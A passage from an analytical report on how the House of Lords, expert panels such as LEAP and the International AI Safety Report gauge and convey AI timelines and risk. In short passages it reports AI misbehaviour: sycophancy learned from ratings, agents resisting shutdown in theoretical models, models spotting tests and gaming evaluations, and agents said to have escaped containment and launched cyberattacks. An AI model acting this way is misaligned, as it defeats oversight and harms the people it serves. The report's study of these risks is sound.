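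Stuart Russell, one of the fellows in Etzioni's poll, made a version of the argument to the committee a week later. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 19 September, he largely agreed that existing language models posed limited risks. He called them "a piece of the puzzle" of building superintelligent machines. He thought the biggest missing piece was long-term planning in the real world. A program that plays the board game Go can plan 60 or 70 moves ahead, but a robot that sends its motors a command every millisecond would use up 70 steps in less than a tenth of a second. People manage because they plan in layers, deciding first to attend a committee meeting and only later which foot to put forward.

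Russell said that many research groups were working on such problems and making rapid progress. Some of his "distinguished colleagues" thought there might be "as little as five years to figure out what to do". He was a little more conservative, but could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20 years.

The committee quoted Russell's remark about 20 years but left out the one about five years. The quotation is accurate, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that he expected superintelligence in about 20 years, or later, when he had said only that he could not rule out an earlier date. The omitted remark was also the part of his answer most relevant to policy, because it gave his colleagues' estimate of how long people had left to work out protections. A government that waited three years would use up more than half of that time.

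Russell also described dangers that do not require a superintelligent machine. Simple learning programs that set market prices have learned to keep prices high together without communicating. Russell suggested that AI systems that talk to hundreds of millions of people might similarly make Western countries and China gradually more hostile to each other, until a nuclear war began and nobody knew why. Lord Griffiths of Burry Port told Russell that he had said all this with a smile and that it "frightened the life out of me". The scenario is speculative, and Russell offered no probability for it. But if he was right that it could happen, a survey's forecast of when human-level AI will arrive is a poor guide to when the danger begins.

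The committee also shortened the evidence of Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of Cohere, which builds and sells language models. It reported that he did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". In the hearing, he went on to say that they did not need a national response on the same level as nuclear proliferation or climate change. He was talking about language models, as the chair had asked him to, but the committee's conclusion is about existential risks in general, which might come from another kind of AI or from language models combined with new methods.

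### No agreed warning signs

Before giving its verdict on existential risk, the committee discussed catastrophic risks, such as a terrorist group using AI to make a biological weapon, or a failure of water and power supplies. It judged these "not likely" within three years but did not rule them out. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had confirmed that there were no agreed warning indicators for them, though she said scientists understood the indicators for pandemics well.

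The committee called the lack of indicators for a "rapid and uncontrollable escalation of capabilities" an "intelligence blind spot", and asked the government's AI Safety Institute to publish such indicators as an immediate priority. It had also written that unexpected, game-changing leaps in AI's ability to solve real-world problems were difficult to forecast and a "realistic possibility", which means a 40 to 50 per cent chance on the yardstick.

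The committee's confidence about the next decade is hard to reconcile with how little it knew about sudden leaps in capability. The two views are not strictly contradictory. Seismologists have no reliable warning signs for earthquakes, but centuries of records still let them say that a devastating one in London is very unlikely in the next ten years. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, so the committee's confidence had to come from an understanding of how the technology would develop, which the committee said was missing.

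The lack of indicators also weakens the committee's advice that the government should "monitor all eventualities", since officials would not know what to look for. The committee asked for indicators of catastrophic risk but did not mention them when discussing existential risk, though many would apply to both. For example, a model that can copy itself to other computers and improve its own code would be a warning sign of either.

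### In the committee's defence

The report's strength is its recommendations, which include much of what people worried about existential risk want. The committee thought it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary promises from a few companies, and called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models. It wanted developers to build systems that are safe by design instead of adding safeguards afterwards, a distinction Russell had pressed on it. If the government had done all this, it would have been better prepared for the gravest dangers, however likely the committee said they were.

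The committee also had good reason to worry that present harms were being neglected. The Internet Watch Foundation had confirmed that people were already using AI to make realistic images of child sexual abuse. Russia's campaign in the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million, and Lyric Jain, whose company tracks disinformation, estimated that the material for a similar campaign could now be made for $1,000. When the committee asked ministers whether they were expanding their work against such threats, they declined to give details. Yet the government had just hosted an international summit on the dangers of the most advanced AI. The committee might fairly conclude that ministers needed to be pressed to pay more attention to present harms.

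The committee had weaker support for its claim that existential risk was a distraction. It cited a lawyer and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed rules based on what the firm called speculative claims of risk. Both gave opinions, and the firm's is open to the same suspicion of self-interest that the committee raised about AI companies. The committee gave no example of staff or money being moved from work on fraud or abuse to work on existential risk, which would have been better evidence.

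The committee's most confident prediction was that there would be no existential catastrophe within three years. That period ends in February 2027, and a catastrophe before then still looks extremely unlikely. This is only mild support for the committee's judgement, because most of its critics would have made the same prediction. Its ten-year prediction runs until 2034.

### The debate and the government's view

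The full House debated the report in November 2024, after Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government. Stowell, the committee's chair, said that its overall assessment "looks sound". According to Hansard, she said that AI would not bring about societal collapse, "as some of the gloomiest commentators suggest", and that the greatest danger was failing to seize the opportunities. She was pleased that the government had taken up some of the committee's suggestions for a register of AI risks. But she said that the country still needed better early warning of catastrophic risks, and that this was becoming more important as AI grew more able to act on its own. The committee had called for indicators to give such warning as an immediate priority nine months earlier.

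Lord Knight of Weymouth, who had joined the committee after it finished the report, praised it but drew a different conclusion about extinction. He agreed that a catastrophe caused by AI was "not an imminent risk" but said it still needed a regulatory response. He argued that superintelligent systems would be far more dangerous than existing ones, and that world leaders, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies had recognised that AI could pose a risk of extinction. He compared AI to medicine and defence, where governments limit development before a disaster happens. Because his case for regulation did not depend on the danger being close, Knight could accept everything the committee had said about the next three years and still reject its advice.

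The government's specialists have since come to expect powerful AI sooner than the committee's account suggested. The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, spent two years testing more than 30 of the most advanced systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an extraordinary pace of development, with AI matching or surpassing human experts in a growing number of fields. The Institute considers it "plausible" that this pace will lead "in the coming years" to AI widely acknowledged as AGI.

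"Plausible" is not on the yardstick, and "the coming years" could mean three or fifteen, so this is no easier for ministers to turn into a probability than the committee's phrases were. But the Institute bases its view on what AI systems did when it tested them, and ministers can track such results from year to year. Its tests cover cyber attack, chemistry and biology, where the committee had seen some of the most likely routes to catastrophe. The results could become the warning indicators the committee wanted, if ministers decide in advance which results should trigger action and what that action should be.

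## Repeated expert panels and how past forecasts have fared

The 2016 White House subcommittee wanted surveys repeated often enough to measure changes in opinion, and tournaments that reward accurate forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes close to combining the two. The institute asks the same people new questions every month, and anyone can check the answers to many of them within a year or two.

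### The same people, every month

The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, describes a panel of 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments on geopolitical questions, and about 1,400 members of the American public. The monthly waves began in June 2025 and should continue through 2028. Not everyone answers each time, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had replies from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

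A LEAP "expert" is therefore often not an AI researcher, though this seems to have made little difference to the results. In the first three waves, the institute compared pairs of expert groups 408 times and found a statistically significant difference in 32 cases, or 8 per cent, when chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. Individual experts disagreed a great deal, but their professions did not explain the disagreement. For example, economists did not stand out as notably sceptical or industry staff as notably enthusiastic.

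Each LEAP wave has its own theme. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, from June and July 2026, which was about the benefits of AI and produced no AGI date. The latest LEAP timeline comes from Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Institute asked panellists how likely it was that, before 2100, "more than 50% of LEAP panelists will agree" that AGI exists, and in which year they expected this if it happened at all. The experts' median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

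The institute asks about agreement because nobody can look up whether AGI exists as they could a test score. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040, but expects colleagues to argue about it until 2045, should therefore answer 2045. The definition also varies within the institute's post. The main text sets the standard at the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote describes a system that beats the top human performance on most non-physical work.

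In 2025, the institute misinterpreted the answers to a similarly worded question. It had asked what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23 per cent, which the institute reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post by the blogger titotal, discusses the error. An expected share of votes is not a probability, since a candidate whom everyone expects to win 55 per cent of the vote may be almost certain to win the election. The institute corrected its text. The Wave 8 question asks for a probability, so its results don't have this problem.

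Wave 8 also repeated a question from Wave 1 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists used a scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the average expected level rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 per cent moved up and 11 per cent moved down by more than one level.

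Part of the thirteen-year jump between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys could come from a change in who replied. LEAP's smaller shift could not, because LEAP asks the same people again. Sarma and colleagues hope that these repeated answers will help to separate real changes of mind from noise. The first results suggest plenty of noise, since nearly as many people lowered their forecasts by a large amount as raised them by a large amount, even though AI was improving quickly in those months. But the institute published no such comparison for AGI dates, so nobody can yet say how the panel's timelines are changing.

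### Three quarters of researchers doubt a method

In March 2025 the AAAI, the association whose fellows Etzioni had polled, published a report on the future of AI research. Francesca Rossi, its outgoing president, led the report, which covers 17 topics, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). The panel of 24 researchers also surveyed 475 people, of whom 67 per cent were academics and 53 per cent were from North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Of the respondents, 76 per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

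The question behind this figure was about a method, and respondents gave no dates for AGI. People who doubt short timelines often quote the figure as if three quarters of researchers had said that AGI is far away.

Suppose Farah thinks that more computing power and data won't be enough to reach AGI, but that someone will probably find the missing idea within five years. Greg thinks that scaling up will be enough, but that building the chips and power stations will take forty years. Only Farah belongs to the 76 per cent, yet Farah expects AGI 35 years sooner than Greg.

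The figure has some bearing on timelines. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, forecasters can't tell when it will arrive by extending current trends, and they should spread the probability over a wider range of dates. But it is hard to say what respondents counted as a current approach. Todd lists four drivers of recent progress: training on ever more data, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), giving models longer to think, and software that lets them act as agents. Respondents might have had all four in mind, or only the first. The Decoder's headline also drops the word "scaling", so a language model that became an AGI through a new training method would prove the headline wrong but not the respondents.

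### Dates from people closer to the work

People who work on advanced AI and its dangers give much earlier dates than LEAP's experts. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled 59 people before they attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. It defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045, five years before LEAP's median.

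The definitions can't explain much of this gap. LEAP's standard of performance is higher, but it leaves out physical work, and several of the safety leaders said they would have given earlier dates if the question had been about computer jobs alone. The gap is probably mainly due to who the respondents were. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to make a career of AI safety, and would be unlikely to be invited to this summit. The organisers acknowledged that the group was self-selected, and one critic in the comments said that most of those invited shared the outlook of a few closely linked organisations.

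The answers were also unusually close together, with a spread of five years. By one commenter's reading of AI Impacts' 2023 results, the middle half of researchers' median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The five-year spread is more likely to reflect a shared outlook than a sudden gain in knowledge. The 2033 date could still be right, because people who study a subject closely may understand it better, but the 59 answers are much weaker evidence for it than independent forecasts would be.

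National security practitioners, who didn't choose their careers because of AGI, also gave an early date. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median practitioner's best guess was 2032, with 90 per cent confidence that AGI would arrive by 2040. They have less reason to be biased towards short timelines, but they may also know less about AI and be repeating what they hear from AI companies.

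The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small team that builds its own forecasting model and wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no large deliberate slowdown. Their biggest reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR thought Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then extended several recent trends, most of which pointed to a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

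Readers can check this forecast's reasoning and replace the assumptions they disagree with, which is an advantage over any survey median. But much of it depends on an estimate for a single company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The team's own model had also just failed badly. Less than three months earlier, even with its most bullish member's assumptions, it had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 per cent chance. The team was right to change its mind, but the forecast could change again, given how much it changed in three months.

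| Group | Asked in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI could automate over 90% of 2025 roles | Median 2033 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI could automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

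An official could honestly write "experts expect" before any of these forecasts. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published in November 2026 on a news site about US government technology, had a headline in which experts said that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. The LEAP panel had given its much later dates only six months before, though so much happened in those months that its members might give different dates now.

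### Keeping score

One way to choose between forecasters is to check their earlier predictions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that have since been settled, four of which were about what AI could do. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

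| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions across academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Both were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and they expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. In 2017, Grace and colleagues had mentioned a similar finding about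 political experts, but they hoped that AI experts would do better because progress in many technologies is steady over long periods, even though single breakthroughs are unpredictable.

LEAP's forecasts are newer and cover a shorter period. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many of them with events up to October 2026. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and the comparison includes his own forecasts.

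| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected AI to master it by the end of 2030. Todd, more bullish than most, expected a score of 32% by the end of 2026. | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average of every group. | 53% by the end of 2025 |
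| METR time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by early May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The METR figures are the length of software task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The best model's figure was 1.5 hours when Wave 8 opened. Before the wave closed three weeks later, a new model had achieved most of the progress that experts expected for all of 2026.

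Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, slightly. Things the company heads expected within six months mostly took six to eighteen. The ranking does not hold for every question. On METR's measure, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts did, and thought AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years before the experts' date. Even *AI 2027*, which many readers thought wildly aggressive, underestimated revenue. It projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for its leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually about $65 billion.

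Underestimates are common, but forecasters did better on some other questions. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there has been none. The AI Futures Project scored a separate set of forecasts for 2025 and found that, as a group, the forecasters were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In the late summer of 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the prize problems, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is about 4 per cent a year if spread evenly. Todd gave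 a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He reports that AI solved one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, in September 2026, less than two years after the AI Impacts survey. An AI-assisted proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

### From missed benchmarks to human-level AI

The size of these errors can't reliably be used to correct the long-range dates, because nobody knows whether the remaining obstacles to AGI are like FrontierMath problems. Todd expected FrontierMath to take until 2030, but it took AI at most a quarter of the expected time. If LEAP's experts were wrong about AGI by the same factor, their 24-year wait would shrink to six years and the date would be 2032, close to the safety leaders' 2033.

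There are good reasons to doubt it. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from every failure. Rewiring a house or running a company for a year offers much less practice and slower feedback. HLMI requires AI to do every task, so success in mathematics brings it closer only if AI also speeds up research on the tasks that are slowest to automate. Lifland and colleagues think this is starting to happen, and it is the main point on which forecasters with short and long timelines disagree.

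Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks has also failed to show whose timelines to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as those who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's test scores but disagree by decades about AGI because only one of them thinks the tests measure progress towards it. Likewise, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about existential risk.

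The timing of the scoring creates a bias too. If AI does something in 2026 that was forecast for 2054, the forecast is already known to be too late, but a forecast of 2030 can't be shown to be too early until that year. Scoring long-range forecasts after only a year or two will therefore turn up mostly underestimates of progress, even if forecasters err equally in both directions. AI Impacts asks about dozens of tasks, and AI would probably manage a few of them surprisingly early even if the forecasts were good on the whole. Questions with a fixed date avoid this bias. The 2022 tournament's questions about test scores had fixed dates, so its modest result is stronger evidence than the more striking one in mathematics.

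Forecasts that AI would arrive early have often failed, some of them recently. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions, and four had missed. The misses included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most publicized predictions, so its one-in-five success rate is not a fair measure of AI forecasting as a whole. A missed deadline also doesn't show how late the event will be.

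Sarma and colleagues raise an older worry that forecasters habitually place AGI 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year. They leave open whether the 2023 survey is another example. If habit alone explained the forecasts, the predicted wait would stay about the same from one survey to the next. In AI Impacts' surveys it fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, which looks more like a response to events. But 24 years is still within the 15-to-25-year range, and so is the wait that LEAP's experts predicted in 2026. If the next few surveys also produce forecasts of about twenty years, the worry will be hard to dismiss.

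Forecasters with a good record on AI capabilities may find future developments harder to predict. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that they have predicted technical progress well but politics, economics and culture badly, and that these last three now matter more to how AI will develop. A war over chips or an international pause could delay human-level AI by years, and nobody could predict either event from benchmark trends.

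On balance, the record is a good reason to give more probability to early dates than the surveys did, but it offers little reason to replace 2047 or 2050 with another specific year. This may be enough for a government, because how soon it needs to start preparing depends more on the probability of early dates than on the median.

A more direct test will come by 2030. Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put it at 1 per cent and the experts at 9 per cent.

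## How the International AI Safety Report handles timelines

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, for which British officials had written their discussion paper on frontier AI. Governments at the summit agreed to support an international report by scientists on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and how to prevent it. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The House of Lords committee knew the timeline surveys only through someone else's summary, whereas the report lists the newest survey in its references. Even so, it mostly gives ministers a range of expert views instead of a date.

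### Who writes it

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, chairs the project. A group of researchers wrote the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations each nominated a member of an advisory panel, which helped to set the scope and commented on the full draft. The UK government ran the secretariat but agreed that the scientists would control the content.

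The report's contributors had such different views that they were unlikely to agree on a date for human-level AI. Britain's nominee was Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser. The senior advisers included Stuart Russell, Edward Felten, who had worked on the 2016 White House report, and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take part in AI Impacts' survey.

Bengio kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but both full editions had reviewers from companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists panel nominees from 29 countries. The United States is not among them, though a US Commerce Department official sat on the panel for the first two editions. The US government, which has the most power over the leading AI companies, therefore has less of a stake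 in the findings than it had before.

Panel members who still disagreed with the interim text could have their objections printed in an annex called "Differing views", but only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, did. He thought the tone "excessively negative" and feared that readers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which would weaken the report's influence on policymakers. He also wanted more on human rights and on the effects of AI on education and democracy. The contents pages of the two full editions list no such annex. Their summaries use "some experts" and "others" to describe disagreement, so readers cannot tell who holds each view or how many do.

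### Slow, rapid or extremely rapid

The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Bengio warns readers not to confuse this with AGI, a much more demanding idea. Human-level AI therefore comes up only as one possible result of further progress, and the editions mostly discuss how fast that progress will be.

| Edition | Future progress | Trend figures in the summary |
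|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Experts variously support slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress | By the end of 2026, 40 to 100 times as much computing power for training as in 2023 |
| Full, January 2025 | "Slow to extremely rapid" in the coming months and years | About 100 times as much by the end of 2026, and 10,000 times by 2030 |
| Full, February 2026 | By 2030, progress could stall, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically | AI agents reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier |

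The interim edition describes the disagreement behind the range. Some researchers thought that much more computing power, with perhaps a few moderate new ideas, could produce AI that performed at a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks. Others thought that existing systems lacked essential parts of intelligence, such as common sense and an understanding of cause and effect, and that more computing power would not fix this. On their view, human-level AI needed a conceptual breakthrough, and because such breakthroughs are rare and unpredictable, it "could take many years". The edition gives no date or probability for either view.

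The trend figures do not give a date for human-level AI either. The computing power developers used to train their leading models had been growing about fourfold each year, and the projections in the first two editions roughly extend that growth. The interim edition adds that training methods might become 3 to 20 times more efficient by the end of 2026. Combined with the projected growth in computing power, this gives an effective increase of between 120 and 2,000 times, a very wide range. Even an exact forecast of computing power in 2030 would not give a date, because researchers can predict fairly well how a larger model's average performance will improve, but not when a particular ability will appear. For example, language models became able to add large numbers accurately only once they reached a certain size.

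The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* comes closer to giving a timeline in its key findings. It says that some experts think certain risks are "decades away", while others think AI could cause society-scale harm "within the next few years". But the risks in question include mass job losses, hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI. An expert might well expect AI-enabled hacking next year and loss of control in 2060, and the report's sentence does not allow for that combination of views. It makes the disagreement look like one between optimists and pessimists, when part of it may be about which danger people have in mind.

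That edition was also out of date before it was published. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself" had until recently thought out of reach. He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or speed up. The team has since issued shorter updates between editions, which helps, but the half-hour figure in the 2026 edition still became outdated quickly. By early May, METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time had passed three hours, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

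The 2026 edition is more useful to a planner. In his foreword, Bengio says it draws on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute (which runs the LEAP panel) to give more specific scenarios and forecasts. The summary describes three paths with a fixed end date and gives examples of what might cause two of them. Shortages of data or energy could slow progress, and AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it, so officials can watch for both. The AI Futures Project, whose member Eli Lifland was an informal reviewer of this edition, thought by November 2026 that the acceleration had started.

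### The survey behind "a subset of researchers"

The interim edition's section on future capabilities cites no survey of timelines. The section on loss of control cites AI Impacts' 2023 survey when explaining why an old worry had become more prominent. According to that section, "a subset of researchers" now believed that sufficiently advanced AI agents could arrive sooner than previously thought. The sentence cites three sources: a paper on managing AI risks with Bengio as first author, Bengio's statement to the US Senate, and the preprint of the survey.

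The sentence contains no figure and no indication that one of its references is a survey. The survey's median date for HLMI was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous round. "A subset" is a cautious description of that change, and it isn't wrong, because a minority who changed their minds a lot could shift the average, but it makes the finding sound like the opinion of a faction. The survey question was also about machines that can do every task, and an AI agent could be dangerous long before it could do that.

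The survey had also asked about loss of control, and the median respondent put the chance that it would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent. The interim edition left this out. To show what researchers thought, it cited a one-sentence statement, signed by several hundred of them, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. As it noted, the statement doesn't mention loss of control, and it gives no probability. The survey's figure has weaknesses, including the low response rate and the effect of the question's wording, but it was better evidence about opinion than a list of signatures, which cannot show how many people declined to sign.

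### Losing control

The interim edition details the arguments for and against worrying. Companies want to build agents that plan and act with little supervision. AI systems sometimes meet a stated goal in ways nobody intended. For example, a chatbot trained on users' ratings can learn to agree with whatever the user believes. Mathematical models of ideal agents also suggest that a capable planner would gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help achieve a wide range of goals.

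The objection is that most of these models give the agent a random goal, while developers have a good deal of influence over what their systems aim at. A permanent loss of control also would not have to be a disaster. Computer viruses have long spread beyond anyone's ability to recall them, and the internet has survived. The International AI Safety Report says only that the likelihood of losing control is "highly contentious".

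Both of the first two editions report broad agreement that the AI of the day could not pose this risk, and both sort expert opinion about the future into three groups. Some experts think loss of control implausible and some think it likely. The description of the middle group changed:

- In May 2024 its members saw "low-likelihood risks" that deserved consideration because they would be so severe.
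- In January 2025 they saw a "modest-likelihood risk" that warranted attention for the same reason.

The 2025 sentence also refers to loss of control "within the next several years", while the 2024 sentence has no time limit. A modest chance within several years is much more alarming than a low chance at any time. Between the two, researchers had seen modest advances in relevant abilities, such as using computers autonomously and finding ways to evade oversight. Without a count or a percentage, nobody outside the process can tell whether experts had changed their minds or only the drafting had changed. Neither phrase is on the probability yardstick that British officials use.

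The interim edition also discusses how long preparation would take, which matters as much as the date. If the risk turns out to be large, dealing with it could require fundamental progress in AI safety, and the report does not establish whether this would take "many years of preparatory work". It also leaves open whether sufficiently capable agents will arrive in the medium term and whether protections could be ready in time. A government deciding when to start needs to compare these two timelines, but the report does not estimate either one.

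### The evidence dilemma

None of the editions recommends specific policies. The scientists describe the evidence and leave ministers to decide how cautious to be. The 2025 and 2026 editions call the difficulty of this decision the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may choose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for proof may make "mitigation impossible", in the 2025 edition's words. In the milder wording of the 2026 edition's summary, waiting can leave society "vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts".

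The International AI Safety Report treats uncertainty about timelines as a reason to avoid both waiting and acting hastily. In the White House and Lords reports, by contrast, a distant or unlikely danger became a reason to concentrate on other things.

The scientists did take some positions on priorities. In the conclusion of Bengio's interim report, they wrote that because AI's effects would probably be profound and progress might continue to be rapid, "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need" to build consensus and put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. This conclusion rests on the possibility of fast progress and doesn't depend on a median forecast date. The 2026 edition also sets priorities through its scope, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues explain that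 careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel, cover the broader subjects.

The 2025 edition describes two ways to ease the dilemma: agree on protections in advance and introduce them when new evidence of danger appears, or require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. Under the first approach, development continues unless somebody finds a problem, so it relies on tests that can detect danger. The 2026 edition reports that models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. This is a reason to prefer requiring evidence before release, though that rule would also delay many harmless products, and a developer's evidence may come from the same unreliable tests.

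Bengio speaks more freely under his own name than in the report. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the 2026 edition, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". In the press release, carried by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, he said that the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put safeguards in place remained a critical challenge. By September he was asking for action. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he told the council's members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI agents had recently escaped containment and, against instructions, launched cyberattacks.

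He also co-chairs the UN panel, which published its preliminary report in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that governments need scientific evidence to manage AI well, but may not get clear evidence until it is too late to use it. The press release, as Xinhua quotes it, omits the other half of the dilemma, which is that acting too early also has drawbacks.

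### What a minister can do with a range

The main weakness of this approach is that a forecast ranging from slow to extremely rapid progress cannot be wrong. If 90 of 100 experts thought loss of control implausible, five saw a modest chance and five thought it likely, the 2025 edition's statement that experts hold all three views would be true. It would also be true if the numbers were 10, 30 and 60, but a sensible government would spend far more in that case. Ministers can also cite whichever experts support what they already want to do, whether that is nothing or imposing strict rules.

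The International AI Safety Report left the range so wide for several reasons. It said that there was no agreed method for estimating the chance of losing control or the date of the relevant abilities, and that the opinions of scientists "cannot replace this research". Bengio argued that setting out disagreements honestly helps governments make informed policy and shows where more research is needed. Diplomacy probably played a part too, since nominees of governments as far apart as China and the United States had to accept the text. A range is also harder to misreport than a single number, such as the survey figure that the Lords committee garbled.

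These are good reasons not to present a single date as a scientific finding, but weaker reasons to leave out the range of expert opinion. The report could have given the survey's percentages along with its response rate and framing effects, and ministers would have known whether the worried experts were a small group or half the field.

The interim International AI Safety Report says that experts often disagree about the risks because they have different expectations about what steps society will take and how well those steps will work. This should change how ministers read any such percentages, because some of the people who call a catastrophe unlikely may be assuming that governments will act to prevent it. Similarly, an engineer may expect few deaths from fires in a new tower because she assumes it will have sprinklers. Her estimate would no longer apply if a developer used it to justify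 leaving them out.

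## How official bodies select and pass on expert forecasts

The White House subcommittee reported a consensus without citing a source, the Lords committee reported a single percentage, and the *International AI Safety Report* gave a range. Surveys of AI researchers were available in each case. Much of the difference probably comes from how officials put reports together, a process that researchers have studied closely in the British Parliament.

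### From terms of reference to a draft

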